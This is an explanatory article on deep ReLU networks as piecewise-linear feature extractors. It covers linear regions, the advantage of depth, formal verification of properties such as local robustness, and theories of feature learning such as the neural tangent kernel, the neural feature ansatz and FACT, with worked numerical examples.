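# Deep neural networks as layered nonlinear feature extractors, and what that means for verifying and predicting their behaviour

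## What a deep network computes and what it means to verify it

A deep neural network is a function that passes a list of numbers through a series of layers of simple units and returns another list of numbers. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of animal. People choose the layout of the layers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside them, of which there may be many millions, until the network's answers on a collection of examples are good. Such networks recognise images, transcribe speech, translate text and control machines, and in some of these uses a wrong answer can hurt someone. Formal verification attempts to prove mathematically that a network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried.

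### Layers, and why they need a nonlinear function

Each unit in a layer forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to that number and passes the result, its activation, to the next layer. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which lets positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes a whole layer as

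f(Ax + b)

where x is the list of inputs, the matrix A holds the weights (one row per unit), b holds the biases, and f is the nonlinear function. Layers between the input and the output go by the name of hidden layers, and "deep" means that there are several of them.

Here is a network small enough to work through by hand, the two-unit example network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, a hidden layer of two units, and one output y:

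h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

At x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.25, the two pre-activations are 0.75 and 0.25. Both are positive, so both pass through unchanged and y = 1. At x1 = 0, x2 = 1, they are 1 and −1, so the second unit outputs zero and y is again 1.

Take the ReLUs away and y becomes (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1. The second input cancels, and a single multiplication does the work of the whole network. The same collapse happens at any size. Two layers without a nonlinear function compute A2(A1x + b1) + b2, and multiplying out gives (A2A1)x + (A2b1 + b2), which is one matrix times x plus one vector, in other words a single layer. A hundred such layers fold together in the same way, pair by pair. (The strict name for a map of this kind is affine: linear, plus a constant.)

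A single affine map is not enough for most tasks. A classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can only divide its input space in two along a flat boundary. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very different pixels, while photographs of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may have very similar ones. No weighted sum of raw pixels will group the two dogs together and exclude the wolf. A network with ReLUs between its layers can apply different affine formulas in different parts of the input space.

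### Learned features, training and two common layouts

A feature is something about the input that a network's internal activity represents, such as an edge at a certain place in an image. For decades, as LeCun and colleagues recount, experts wrote programs by hand to turn raw pixels into useful features, and only the simple classifier that used those features learned from data. In deep learning, the features are learned too. In a typical image network, the first layer detects edges, the second detects small arrangements of edges, and later layers combine these into parts of familiar objects. The network learns to detect edges during training because doing so helps reduce its error.

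Training starts with weights that are usually random and examples with known answers. A loss function measures, as a single number, how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Suppose the network outputs 1 for the point (0.5, 0.25) above, the right output is 0.8, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for the weight between h1 and y is the error times h1's activation, 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, so with a step size of 0.1 that weight falls from 1 to 0.985. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the layers by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first. In practice most people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few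 examples at a time. They then measure the trained network on a test set of examples not used in training. Nothing in this procedure enforces a requirement that isn't reflected in the loss.

Convolutional networks are designed for images and other data arranged in a grid. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the units in each feature map share one set of weights, called a filter. Because a pattern can appear anywhere in an image, sharing the filter lets the layer detect it at every position. Pooling layers then merge neighbouring outputs, often by keeping the largest, so that a small shift of the image changes the result little. Bollig points out that a convolutional layer fits the general definition of a layer if the weights of the missing connections are set to zero.

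Current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In its distinctive step, called attention, the network computes a score at each position for every position it may use information from. It turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, then uses them to form a weighted sum of information from those positions. A small network with a hidden layer then processes each position separately, and the model repeats this pair of steps many times. The attention weights matter for proofs because they depend on the input, so the layer multiplies activations by one another and f(Ax + b) no longer describes it.

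### Why proofs about ordinary programs do not carry over directly

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea of proving things about programs to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the factorial. Turing split the routine into single instructions, proved a small fact about each, and combined these facts into the full proof. He could do this because he knew the purpose of the instructions and because the factorial already had a mathematical definition to check the result against.

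In one respect, a network is easier to verify than a conventional program. Its code is short and fully known, and it repeats a few operations: multiplying, adding, and taking the maximum with zero. A feed-forward network, in which data only move from one layer to the next, has no loop whose length depends on the input, so nobody needs to prove that it stops. But the same code can run a digit reader or a malware detector depending on the weights, and no one wrote the weights to a specification.

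Bollig gives two networks that show how hard it can be to tell from a network's code what it computes. Both have two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one output. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs, which a reader can confirm in a line of algebra. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it seems to approximate the maximum. At (−3, −2), however, all three pre-activations are negative, so every hidden unit outputs zero and the network returns its output bias of 0.07, although the maximum is −2.

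For that network, we can at least define a maximum, but nobody can define mathematically when a grid of pixels shows a dog. Bollig adds that anyone who could would probably not need a network. Albarghouthi therefore calls it unrealistic to prove that a network for recognizing dogs is correct in Turing's full sense. People prove narrower statements about it instead, and he is among those who think that finding the right statements is harder than proving them.

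Verifying a network is much easier when a full definition of the correct output exists. In the preprint *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) study 15 small networks whose weights a language model wrote from plain-language specifications, without data or gradient descent. They proved 12 of the 15 exact on every input of a stated domain, each in about a minute of processor time or less. For the network that checks the Luhn checksum, the rule behind card numbers, the domain holds 10^16 inputs and the proof took a tenth of a second. One of the 12 needed a repair first because the language model had written 4 for a constant that should have been 5, which put every date one weekday off. The proofs are fast partly because the weights are mostly small whole numbers or short binary fractions. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026)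 applies the same approach to policies, which are networks that choose actions, so that existing verification tools work on them. Neither paper's approach helps with tasks that lack a full definition, such as recognising a dog. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also concede that for a rule that stands alone, an ordinary program is simpler than a network.

### Properties, counterexamples and verifiers

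The statement to prove about a network is a property, or specification. It joins a condition P on the input to a condition Q on the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the task as deciding whether

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

where f is now the whole network. For the two-unit example network, let P require that x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and let Q require that y is at most 2.5. Does y stay at or below 2.5 over the entire square of allowed inputs? Someone could compute y at a million points of the square, find nothing above 2.5, and still not know, because infinitely many points remain. In the other direction one point is enough. A counterexample is an allowed input on which the network violates the property, and a single point of the square with y above 2.5 would settle the matter.

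Properties of real systems can have the same form. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, a controller takes five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder, including distance, angles and speeds, and picks one of five advisories. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated properties for it, one of which is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

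Most tasks come without engineers who can write such rules, and the property researchers study most is a generic one called local robustness. A network is locally robust at a particular input if no change up to a given size alters its answer. For an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and a size of 0.1, the property covers every image whose pixels are each within 0.1 of the original's. (Some definitions instead limit how much the output scores may change.) A counterexample is called an adversarial example. It is an input almost identical to one that the network classifies correctly, but for which the network gives a different answer. Cordeiro and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with pointing out that even the most accurate networks can misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to notice. Cordeiro and colleagues also argue that a network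 cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the requirement covers inputs that are in no data set.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a verifier as returning either true, or false with a counterexample. Real verifiers often return neither, because they run out of time or their method is too coarse. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property; *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires this in finite time for any network. A useless program can meet either requirement alone, since always answering "unknown" is sound and always answering "proved" leaves nothing unsettled. *Adversarial Robustness of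 Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete. They may fail to prove a true property, but any proof they find holds, and *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) credits such methods with scaling to larger models.

A sound verification method can also be implemented incorrectly. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that bugs can make a verifier claim proofs of false properties, and that a proof claimed by only one verifier is hard to test when no other verifier finds a counterexample. A claimed violation is much easier to check, by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output. The annual competition for these tools therefore requires a verifier that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample if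 another verifier disagrees. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule and the scoring: 10 points for a correct verdict of either kind, nothing for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong verdict.

### Three questions about a network's behaviour

A verifier checks whether a property holds for every input in a set. The property fails if even one input violates it, however rarely that input would occur in use.

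We can estimate how often a network errs on inputs like its training examples by using a test set from the same source, called the training distribution. If a network gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong, its error rate on such images is probably close to 1%. Even so, there could be an adversarial example very close to each of the 9,900 images it got right. A proof of robustness doesn't imply a low error rate either. For example, a network that answers "cat" to everything is locally robust at every image, but it misclassifies every image of a dog.

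People can rarely prove a property over exactly the inputs that a network will receive in operation because, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, that set has no precise mathematical definition in most cases. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions, one around each training example.

Neither a test score nor a proof about familiar inputs establishes what a network does on inputs outside the training distribution. The two-unit example network gives y = 6 at x1 = 3, x2 = 0, which does not contradict the property because the property covers only the square. Even a network with a proof of exactness can go wrong in this way without warning. The shortest-path network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified is exact for distances up to 4,096 and returns 4,096 for every longer one. Because they know this limit, they can recommend flagging any output of exactly 4,096. Nobody has the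 description of the limit needed to build a similar check for a network that classifies photographs.

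## How layers of nonlinear units divide the input space

A ReLU unit multiplies its pre-activation by 1 when the pre-activation is positive (the unit is on) and by 0 otherwise (the unit is off). If the state of every unit is fixed, each layer is affine, so the layers combine into a single affine function of the input. The network is nonlinear only because different inputs turn on different units.

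The two-unit example network has four on/off patterns. Its first unit is on when x1 + x2 is positive and its second when x1 − x2 is positive. Over the square of inputs between −1 and 1, the patterns work out as follows:

| h1 | h2 | Part of the square | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right | 2x1 |
| on | off | top | x1 + x2 |
| off | on | bottom | x1 − x2 |
| off | off | left | 0 |

The boundaries are the square's diagonals, which cut it into four triangles that meet at the centre. The point (0.5, 0.25) lies in the right-hand triangle, so y = 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the layer-by-layer calculation. Neighbouring formulas agree along their shared edge, so the output is continuous, although its slope changes abruptly there. For instance, 2x1 equals x1 + x2 on the diagonal where x1 = x2.

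### One affine formula for each pattern

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. With a fixed pattern, a layer computes D(Ax + b), where D is a matrix with ones on its diagonal for the units that are on and zeros everywhere else. Two hidden layers and an affine output layer give

A3·D2(A2·D1(A1x + b1) + b2) + b3

and this multiplies out to one matrix times x plus one vector. The pre-activation of every unit along the way is also an affine formula in x. The condition that a particular unit is on, or off, is thus a linear inequality, and the inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. (It may extend to infinity.) This polytope is the linear region that belongs to the pattern.

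*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes how to record which units are on for a given input and use that record to derive both the network's linear formula and the inequalities that define where it applies. The formula's coefficients are the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so this part of a ReLU network's behaviour is easy to compute exactly.

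Some combinations of on and off units never occur. Sattelberg and colleagues discuss a small network with inputs x and y in which one unit is on when x + y exceeds −1 and the other when x + y exceeds 0. Any input that switches on the second unit also switches on the first, so only three of the four on/off patterns occur, and the units divide the plane into three parallel bands.

How many regions can a single hidden layer make? Each of its units has one flat boundary between on and off, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and a hyperplane in general. Counting regions then means counting the pieces into which n hyperplanes cut a space, a problem that Zaslavsky solved in 1975. With d inputs, the largest possible number is

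C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. For one input this comes to n + 1. For two inputs and two units it is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the two-unit example network has as many regions as its size allows. Twenty units on two inputs can make at most 211 regions, although 20 units have 2^20, or about a million, conceivable patterns.

In a deeper layer, a unit's boundary is flat within each region made by the earlier layers, but it can bend where it crosses from one region to another. Any ReLU network with N hidden units has at most 2^N regions, the number of possible activation patterns. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* that the same limit holds for convolutional networks. Because convolutional units share filters, their hyperplanes cannot lie in arbitrary positions,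 so a single convolutional layer makes fewer regions than the formula above allows.

### What depth adds

The standard demonstration of the power of depth uses one input x between 0 and 1 and the function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

Up to x = 1/2 only the first unit is on, and t(x) = 2x. Above 1/2 both units are on, and t(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which is why t is called the tent map.

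The function t maps both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6, so later layers treat the two inputs identically. In effect, t folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. Applying t again to its own output therefore gives two tents on the original interval, with peaks at 1/4 and 3/4 and four straight pieces in total. A third application gives eight pieces. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that each tent's output lies between 0 and 1 and is therefore a valid input to the next, so t can be applied any number of times.

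After k applications, 2k units have produced 2^k pieces. (The sum 2h1 − 4h2 needs no extra unit, since the next layer can include it in its weights.) With k = 10, twenty units make 1,024 pieces. A single hidden layer of twenty units makes at most 21 pieces on a line, and would need 1,023 units to make 1,024.

The construction comes from *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015), which wraps each tent in one more ReLU so that the function is zero outside the interval. The proof compares adding functions with composing them. If f has p straight pieces and g has q, their sum has at most p + q, because its slope can only change where the slope of f or g does. But f applied to g can have as many as p × q, because the values of g on each of its pieces can range over every piece of f. A network adds the outputs of units within a layer and composes successive layers,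 so a network of l layers with m ReLU units each has at most (2m)^l pieces.

Telgarsky relates the number of linear pieces to performance on a classification task with 2^k evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A function with few pieces cannot cross the threshold of 1/2 often enough to classify every point correctly. For k = 43, his theorem implies that every two-layer network with up to 2^19 units per layer, about half a million, misclassifies at least a sixth of the points, while a network with two units in each of 86 layers can classify them all correctly.

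Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, had already described the folding for any number of inputs. For example, a layer that computes the absolute values of two inputs folds the plane along both axes and lays its four quadrants on top of one another, so anything the next layer computes there appears in all four. In their construction, a layer with p units for each of d inputs makes p^d copies of the regions that later layers create. Four layers of eight units on two inputs can therefore have at least 16 × 16 × 16 × 37 = 151,552 regions, while a single layer of 32 units can have at most 529.

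These results concern what some choice of weights can achieve, and the choice here is unusual because it makes the function very steep. The slopes of the k-fold tent are 2^k and −2^k, so at k = 10 a change of 0.001 in the input can move the output by about 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network by a norm, which roughly reflects how large its weights are when multiplied through the layers, rather than by its number of units. By this measure, the tent map's norm exceeds a million at k = 10 whatever the depth, and depth offers little or no advantage. The number of units still matters for a verifier that treats units one by one, because twenty units can produce 1,024 regions even when the norm is large.

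It is also unclear how much such a construction can be disturbed before it loses regions. Montúfar and colleagues argue that it is not a rare exception, because any network keeps all its regions if the changes to its weights are small enough. But that threshold can be very low. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a tent-map network, most of the teeth vanished.

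### How many regions networks have in practice

That experiment is part of *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), which examines where ordinary networks fall between the two extremes of a single region, as when all the weights are zero, and 2^N regions. Its theorem covers fully connected networks, in which each unit receives the activations of the entire layer below, with the kind of random weights and biases used to start training. Along any line through the input space, the average number of regions within a given stretch grows in proportion to the number of units, not exponentially with depth.

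Each layer of the tent-map network multiplies the number of regions, but a random layer typically only adds to it. A unit adds a boundary wherever its pre-activation crosses zero. In the tent-map network, every unit's pre-activation swings repeatedly across its whole range, and its bias is set so that every swing crosses zero. A random unit's pre-activation rarely swings that widely that often, and its bias may fall anywhere. On average it crosses zero a roughly constant number of times along the line, so the unit adds a roughly constant number of regions to those already there.

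The theorem allows exceptions because its constant grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the layers. In a network with a hundred units per layer, this sum stays small unless there are very many layers. The tent map uses two units per layer, so the sum is k/2 and the bound permits exponential growth.

Hanin and Rolnick also study how far an input is from the nearest boundary. This distance is the smallest value, across all units, of the pre-activation's size divided by the length of its gradient. In the two-unit example network at (0.5, 0.25), the pre-activations are 0.75 and 0.25, and both gradients have length √2, about 1.41. The two boundaries are therefore 0.53 and 0.18 away, and the nearer one is the diagonal x1 = x2. For random networks, the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units.

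They suggest that this distance is a rough lower limit on the distance to a typical adversarial example, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different answers. This heuristic can't replace a proof of local robustness. The predicted class can change within a region even though the same affine formula applies throughout it, and an average distance doesn't establish a limit for the particular image that someone wants to certify.

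These results are proved only for random weights. To see what training changes, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, to a test accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. They counted regions exactly along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started very close to the number of units, dipped early in training, rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value through 20 passes over the data. The distance to the nearest boundary, measured at 10,000 random points, remained between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units. In a square through three training images, a network with three layers of 64 units had about 40,000 regions, roughly the square of its total number of units, 192. The networks were small and the task was easy, but 40,000 is so far below 2^192 that a moderate error would hardly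 matter.

A verifier faces only a modest number of cases along a line or in a plane, but it can face far more across the full input space. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of patterns at the start of training by the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. They report that the bound stays tight during training, even on pure memorisation tasks, which ought to push the number up. For a network with five inputs, like the ACAS Xu controller, and 300 units, the bound is 300^5, or about 2.4 trillion, against a ceiling of 2^300. For 784 inputs and 192 units, it is 192^784, a number with nearly 1,800 digits, while the ceiling of 2^192 has only 58, so the bound rules out nothing for images. Even a single layer of 192 units on 784 inputs can produce all 2^192 patterns, by Zaslavsky's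 formula.

Counting the regions of a trained network is slow. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) represent each unit's state by a 0–1 variable and use an optimisation program to list the combinations that occur. They use exact counts as a benchmark on MNIST networks with 22 hidden units. Because they consider full enumeration prohibitive in general, they propose a sampling method that gives a lower bound on the count, which holds with a stated probability. This method is orders of magnitude faster when there are many regions.

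*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) distinguishes six definitions of a linear region that researchers have used, sometimes without noticing the difference. Some definitions count the patterns of units that are on or off, while others count pieces of the function the network computes. These counts can differ because two patterns may compute the same formula. One example in the paper is a network with six units that computes the larger of −y and min(0, −x). It has seven patterns, two of which cover no area, but only three distinct formulas.

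Counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so hardly anyone expects an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether the function has more than one piece is NP-complete. Stargalla and colleagues show this by building, for any logical formula, a network that outputs zero everywhere unless some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. If regions are defined as patterns instead, the question is trivial, because there is more than one region whenever some first-layer unit has a nonzero weight. For deeper networks and the definitions based on the function, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the count even to within an exponential factor, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. These are worst-case results, and counting may be much easier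 for a particular network.

### Smooth units, softmax and attention

Exact linear regions exist only because ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Max and average pooling preserve them. Many networks instead use smooth functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope changes at every point. Except in special cases where the curves cancel, no single affine formula is then exact over a set of inputs with any volume, so there is no finite list of regions to check.

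A smooth network can still be close to one with linear regions. In the two-unit example network, ReLU(z) can be replaced with ln(1 + e^(10z))/10, a rounded version of it. The rounded function lies above ReLU, and the gap is largest at z = 0, where it is ln(2)/10, or about 0.07. The new output therefore exceeds the old one by less than 0.14 everywhere, so any upper limit proved for the ReLU network, plus 0.14, holds for the smooth one. Proving a tighter limit would require approximating the curve more closely, with more straight pieces.

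Attention usually turns scores into weights with softmax, which replaces each score s with e^s and divides by the sum of these exponentials. Every weight stays above zero, so no position switches off completely, and changing one score changes all the weights. The scores are themselves products of activations.

A transformer with ReLU hidden layers remains nonlinear even after every unit is fixed as on or off, because its attention weights depend on the input. For example, let two positions hold the numbers a and b, let the attention scores at the first position be a·a and a·b, and let the output there be the sum of a and b weighted by the softmax of those scores. At a = 1, b = 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73. Doubling a changes the weights to 0.98 and 0.02 and the output to 1.96. The output is zero at a = b = 0, so if it were affine, doubling a would have given 1.46.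 A verifier therefore also needs bounds on the remaining nonlinear formula.

### A finite list of cases

For ReLU networks, linear regions reduce a question about infinitely many inputs to a finite number of cases. In the two-unit example, the property to check was that y is at most 2.5 over the whole square. The output y is affine on each of the square's four triangles, so it reaches its maximum on each triangle at a corner. In the right-hand triangle, y equals 2x1, which is 0 at the centre and 2 at the other two corners. The maximum is also 2 in the top and bottom triangles, and y is zero throughout the left-hand one. So y never exceeds 2, and the property is true.

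With more inputs, a polytope has too many corners to check, but linear programming can maximise an affine formula under linear inequalities without listing them. In exact arithmetic, the procedure is sound and complete. If the maximum in any region breaks the property, the point where it occurs is a counterexample; otherwise, the property holds.

Checking local robustness often requires far fewer cases than checking the whole input space. Serra and Ramalingam call a unit stable if it is always on or always off over the set of inputs being checked. If each input of the two-unit example network can move by up to 0.1 from (0.5, 0.25), then x1 + x2 stays between 0.55 and 0.95, and x1 − x2 stays between 0.05 and 0.45. Both units are therefore always on, and the only case is y = 2x1. If each input can move by up to 0.2, x1 − x2 can fall to −0.15, so its unit can be on or off and there are two cases.

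Every unstable unit can double the number of activation patterns to check. A hundred such units allow up to 2^100 patterns, which would take about 40 trillion years to check at a billion per second. Many of those patterns never occur, but determining which ones do also takes computation. Practical verifiers therefore try to bound the output over many regions at once, and split on individual units only where the bounds are too loose.

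## How training produces features and how networks store them

Training can fit a network to its examples by changing what the hidden units respond to, which is called feature learning. In the lazy regime, training instead fits the examples through a very large number of tiny weight changes, which leave the hidden units responding almost exactly as they did at random initialization.

### Fixed kernels and the lazy regime

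*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) contrasts deep networks with kernel models. A kernel model computes W1φ1(x) + … + WNφN(x), where the functions φ are chosen in advance and training adjusts only the weights W. Its kernel, the sum of the products φj(x)φj(x′), measures how similar two inputs x and x′ are in terms of those functions.

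A neural network also has a kernel at each moment of its training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) · (∂f(x′)/∂w)

Here f(x) is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights w. The kernel measures how training on one input changes the output at another. If the output at x′ is too high by e, a small gradient step of size s on half the squared error changes the output at x by about −s × e × K(x, x′).

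In the two-unit example network with its biases held at zero, the hidden activations are 0.75 and 0.25 at input (0.5, 0.25), and 1 and 0 at input (0, 1). The two output weights therefore contribute 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 to the kernel for this pair of inputs. Only the first unit is on at both inputs, and its incoming weights contribute 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so the kernel is 1. If the output at (0.5, 0.25) is too high by 0.2, a gradient step of size 0.1 to correct it also lowers the output at (0, 1) by about 0.02. The step has no effect at (−0.5, 0), where both units are off.

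If the kernel stays the same throughout training, the trained network computes its initial function plus a weighted sum of K(x, xi) over the training inputs xi. However many layers it has, it then behaves like a kernel model whose functions were fixed at random initialization. The usual criterion for feature learning is therefore a substantial change in the kernel during training. The single step above already moves the kernel from 1 to about 0.98.

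The scale of the initial weights can determine how much the kernel changes during training. In a network with two equal weights, f(x) = a·w·x, the kernel at x = 1 is a² + w², which is twice the output. If training has to raise that output by 1 and both weights start at 10, the output goes from 100 to 101 and the kernel from 200 to 202, a change of 1 percent. If both start at 0.1, the output goes from 0.01 to 1.01 and the kernel from 0.02 to 2.02, about a hundredfold increase. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dependence for networks with one hidden layer, where the kernel regime is the limit of very large initial weights. Extreme width can have a similar effect, because so many weights share the change that each barely moves.

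### The neural feature ansatz

The neural feature ansatz, a conjecture by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, is one proposed description of the features a network learns, when it does learn features. An ansatz is an educated guess at a formula. This one relates a layer's weights to the sensitivity of the output, as Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) explain in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*.

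The average gradient outer product (AGOP) measures how sensitive a network's output is to changes in its input. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input at one training example, the outer product gg^T is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gi × gj. The AGOP is the average of these matrices over all training examples. For any direction z of length one, z^T(AGOP)z is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves along z. The output is most sensitive along the eigenvectors of the AGOP with the largest eigenvalues.

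Now let W be the weight matrix of the layer. If the input moves by z, the pre-activations move by Wz, whose squared length is z^T(W^TW)z. So W^TW records how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. The ansatz is that after training

W^TW ∝ (AGOP)^α

for some positive power α, where taking the power keeps the eigenvectors and raises the eigenvalues to α. In words, a trained layer amplifies the directions that matter to the output and suppresses the others. For a deeper layer, the same formula uses the gradient with respect to that layer's input.

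Sparse parity illustrates what the ansatz predicts. Suppose an input has 50 coordinates, each randomly 1 or −1, and the correct output is x1·x2, so the other 48 coordinates are irrelevant. The gradient is (x2, x1, 0, …, 0). The first two diagonal entries of its outer product are x2² and x1², which are always 1, and the entries beside them are x1·x2, which averages to zero. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) therefore has 1 in the first two diagonal entries and 0 everywhere else. The ansatz predicts that the first layer will amplify x1 and x2 equally and ignore the other 48 coordinates.

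Tansley and colleagues report that Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed the relation in feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks and in transformers. There are also proofs for networks without nonlinear functions. If each of L layers amplifies a direction by a factor s, the output's gradient has size s^L. The AGOP then has an eigenvalue of s^(2L), and W^TW has the eigenvalue s², which is the 1/L power of s^(2L). Tansley and colleagues prove that the ansatz holds with α = 1/L throughout training if neighbouring layers start balanced in this way. If they start unbalanced, weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, makes the discrepancy shrink exponentially. In one experiment with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between the two sides of the formula rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it.

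The ansatz also gives an algorithm, the recursive feature machine, which fits a standard kernel method, computes the AGOP of the fitted function, uses it to rescale the inputs, and repeats. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, ran it on 120 tabular data sets and measured an average accuracy of 85.1 percent, a modest gain over the 83.7 percent for the same kernel without the rescaling.

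Nonlinear networks can violate the ansatz, and the two-unit example network does. Its gradient is (2, 0) in the right-hand triangle of the square, (1, 1) in the top one, (1, −1) in the bottom one and zero in the left one. Averaged over the square, the AGOP has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so W^TW has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, but raising 1.5 and 0.5 to the same positive power never makes them equal. Up to scale, this network is a 45-degree rotation of a counterexample from Tansley and colleagues, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2). They point out that a two-unit network without biases can compute their function in essentially only one way. A wider network can compute the same function with weights that satisfy the ansatz.

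### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive an alternative from a condition that must hold once training has converged. At that point the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero. Let λ be the strength of the weight decay, n the number of examples, hi the input to the layer on example i, and gi the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output. Then

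λW + (1/n) Σ gi·hi^T = 0

Multiply from the left by W^T. By the chain rule, W^Tgi is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, written qi here. Rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT:

W^TW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ qi·hi^T

A network with one weight is enough to check the theorem. Let f(x) = wx, with a single training example x = 1 whose correct output is 1, half the squared error as the loss, and λ = 0.1. Weight decay stops w at 1/1.1, or about 0.909, just short of a perfect fit. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (0.909 − 1) × 0.909 = −0.0826. Dividing by −0.1 gives 0.826, which is 0.909². The small remaining error balances the pull of weight decay, and the theorem recovers the weights from such errors, whereas the AGOP contains only sensitivities.

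The two formulas often lead to similar features. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built recursive feature machines on both and ran them on parities of two, three and four coordinates out of 50, with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples. Both versions found the relevant coordinates, and their feature matrices looked very similar. They also trained the machines on addition modulo 61, in which numbers wrap around as on a 61-hour clock. After training on half of all pairs of numbers, the machines eventually got every pair in the other half right, following a delay known as grokking. Both feature matrices had the same repeating block structure but different entries, so two different sets of features solved the task equally well.

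A partial explanation for the agreement is that, for a common class of kernels, both updates are weighted sums of the same terms over pairs of training inputs. The weights differ, but both sets are larger for pairs that are similar under the current features. In the modular addition task, the two sets of weights were close to proportional.

In five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, FACT generally correlated better with the final weights than the ansatz did. To show how much the two can differ, Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a data set in which the correct output is 0.02·x1·x2 + x3·x4 and all but about one input in 100,000 is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output is sensitive only to x1 and x2, which therefore dominate the AGOP. But to fit the rare inputs, the network must also compute x3·x4, which needs much larger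 weights because its coefficient is 50 times greater. After training, the cosine similarity with W^TW was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP. A network's largest weights may therefore serve inputs that almost never occur, and an average over typical inputs will not reveal those weights.

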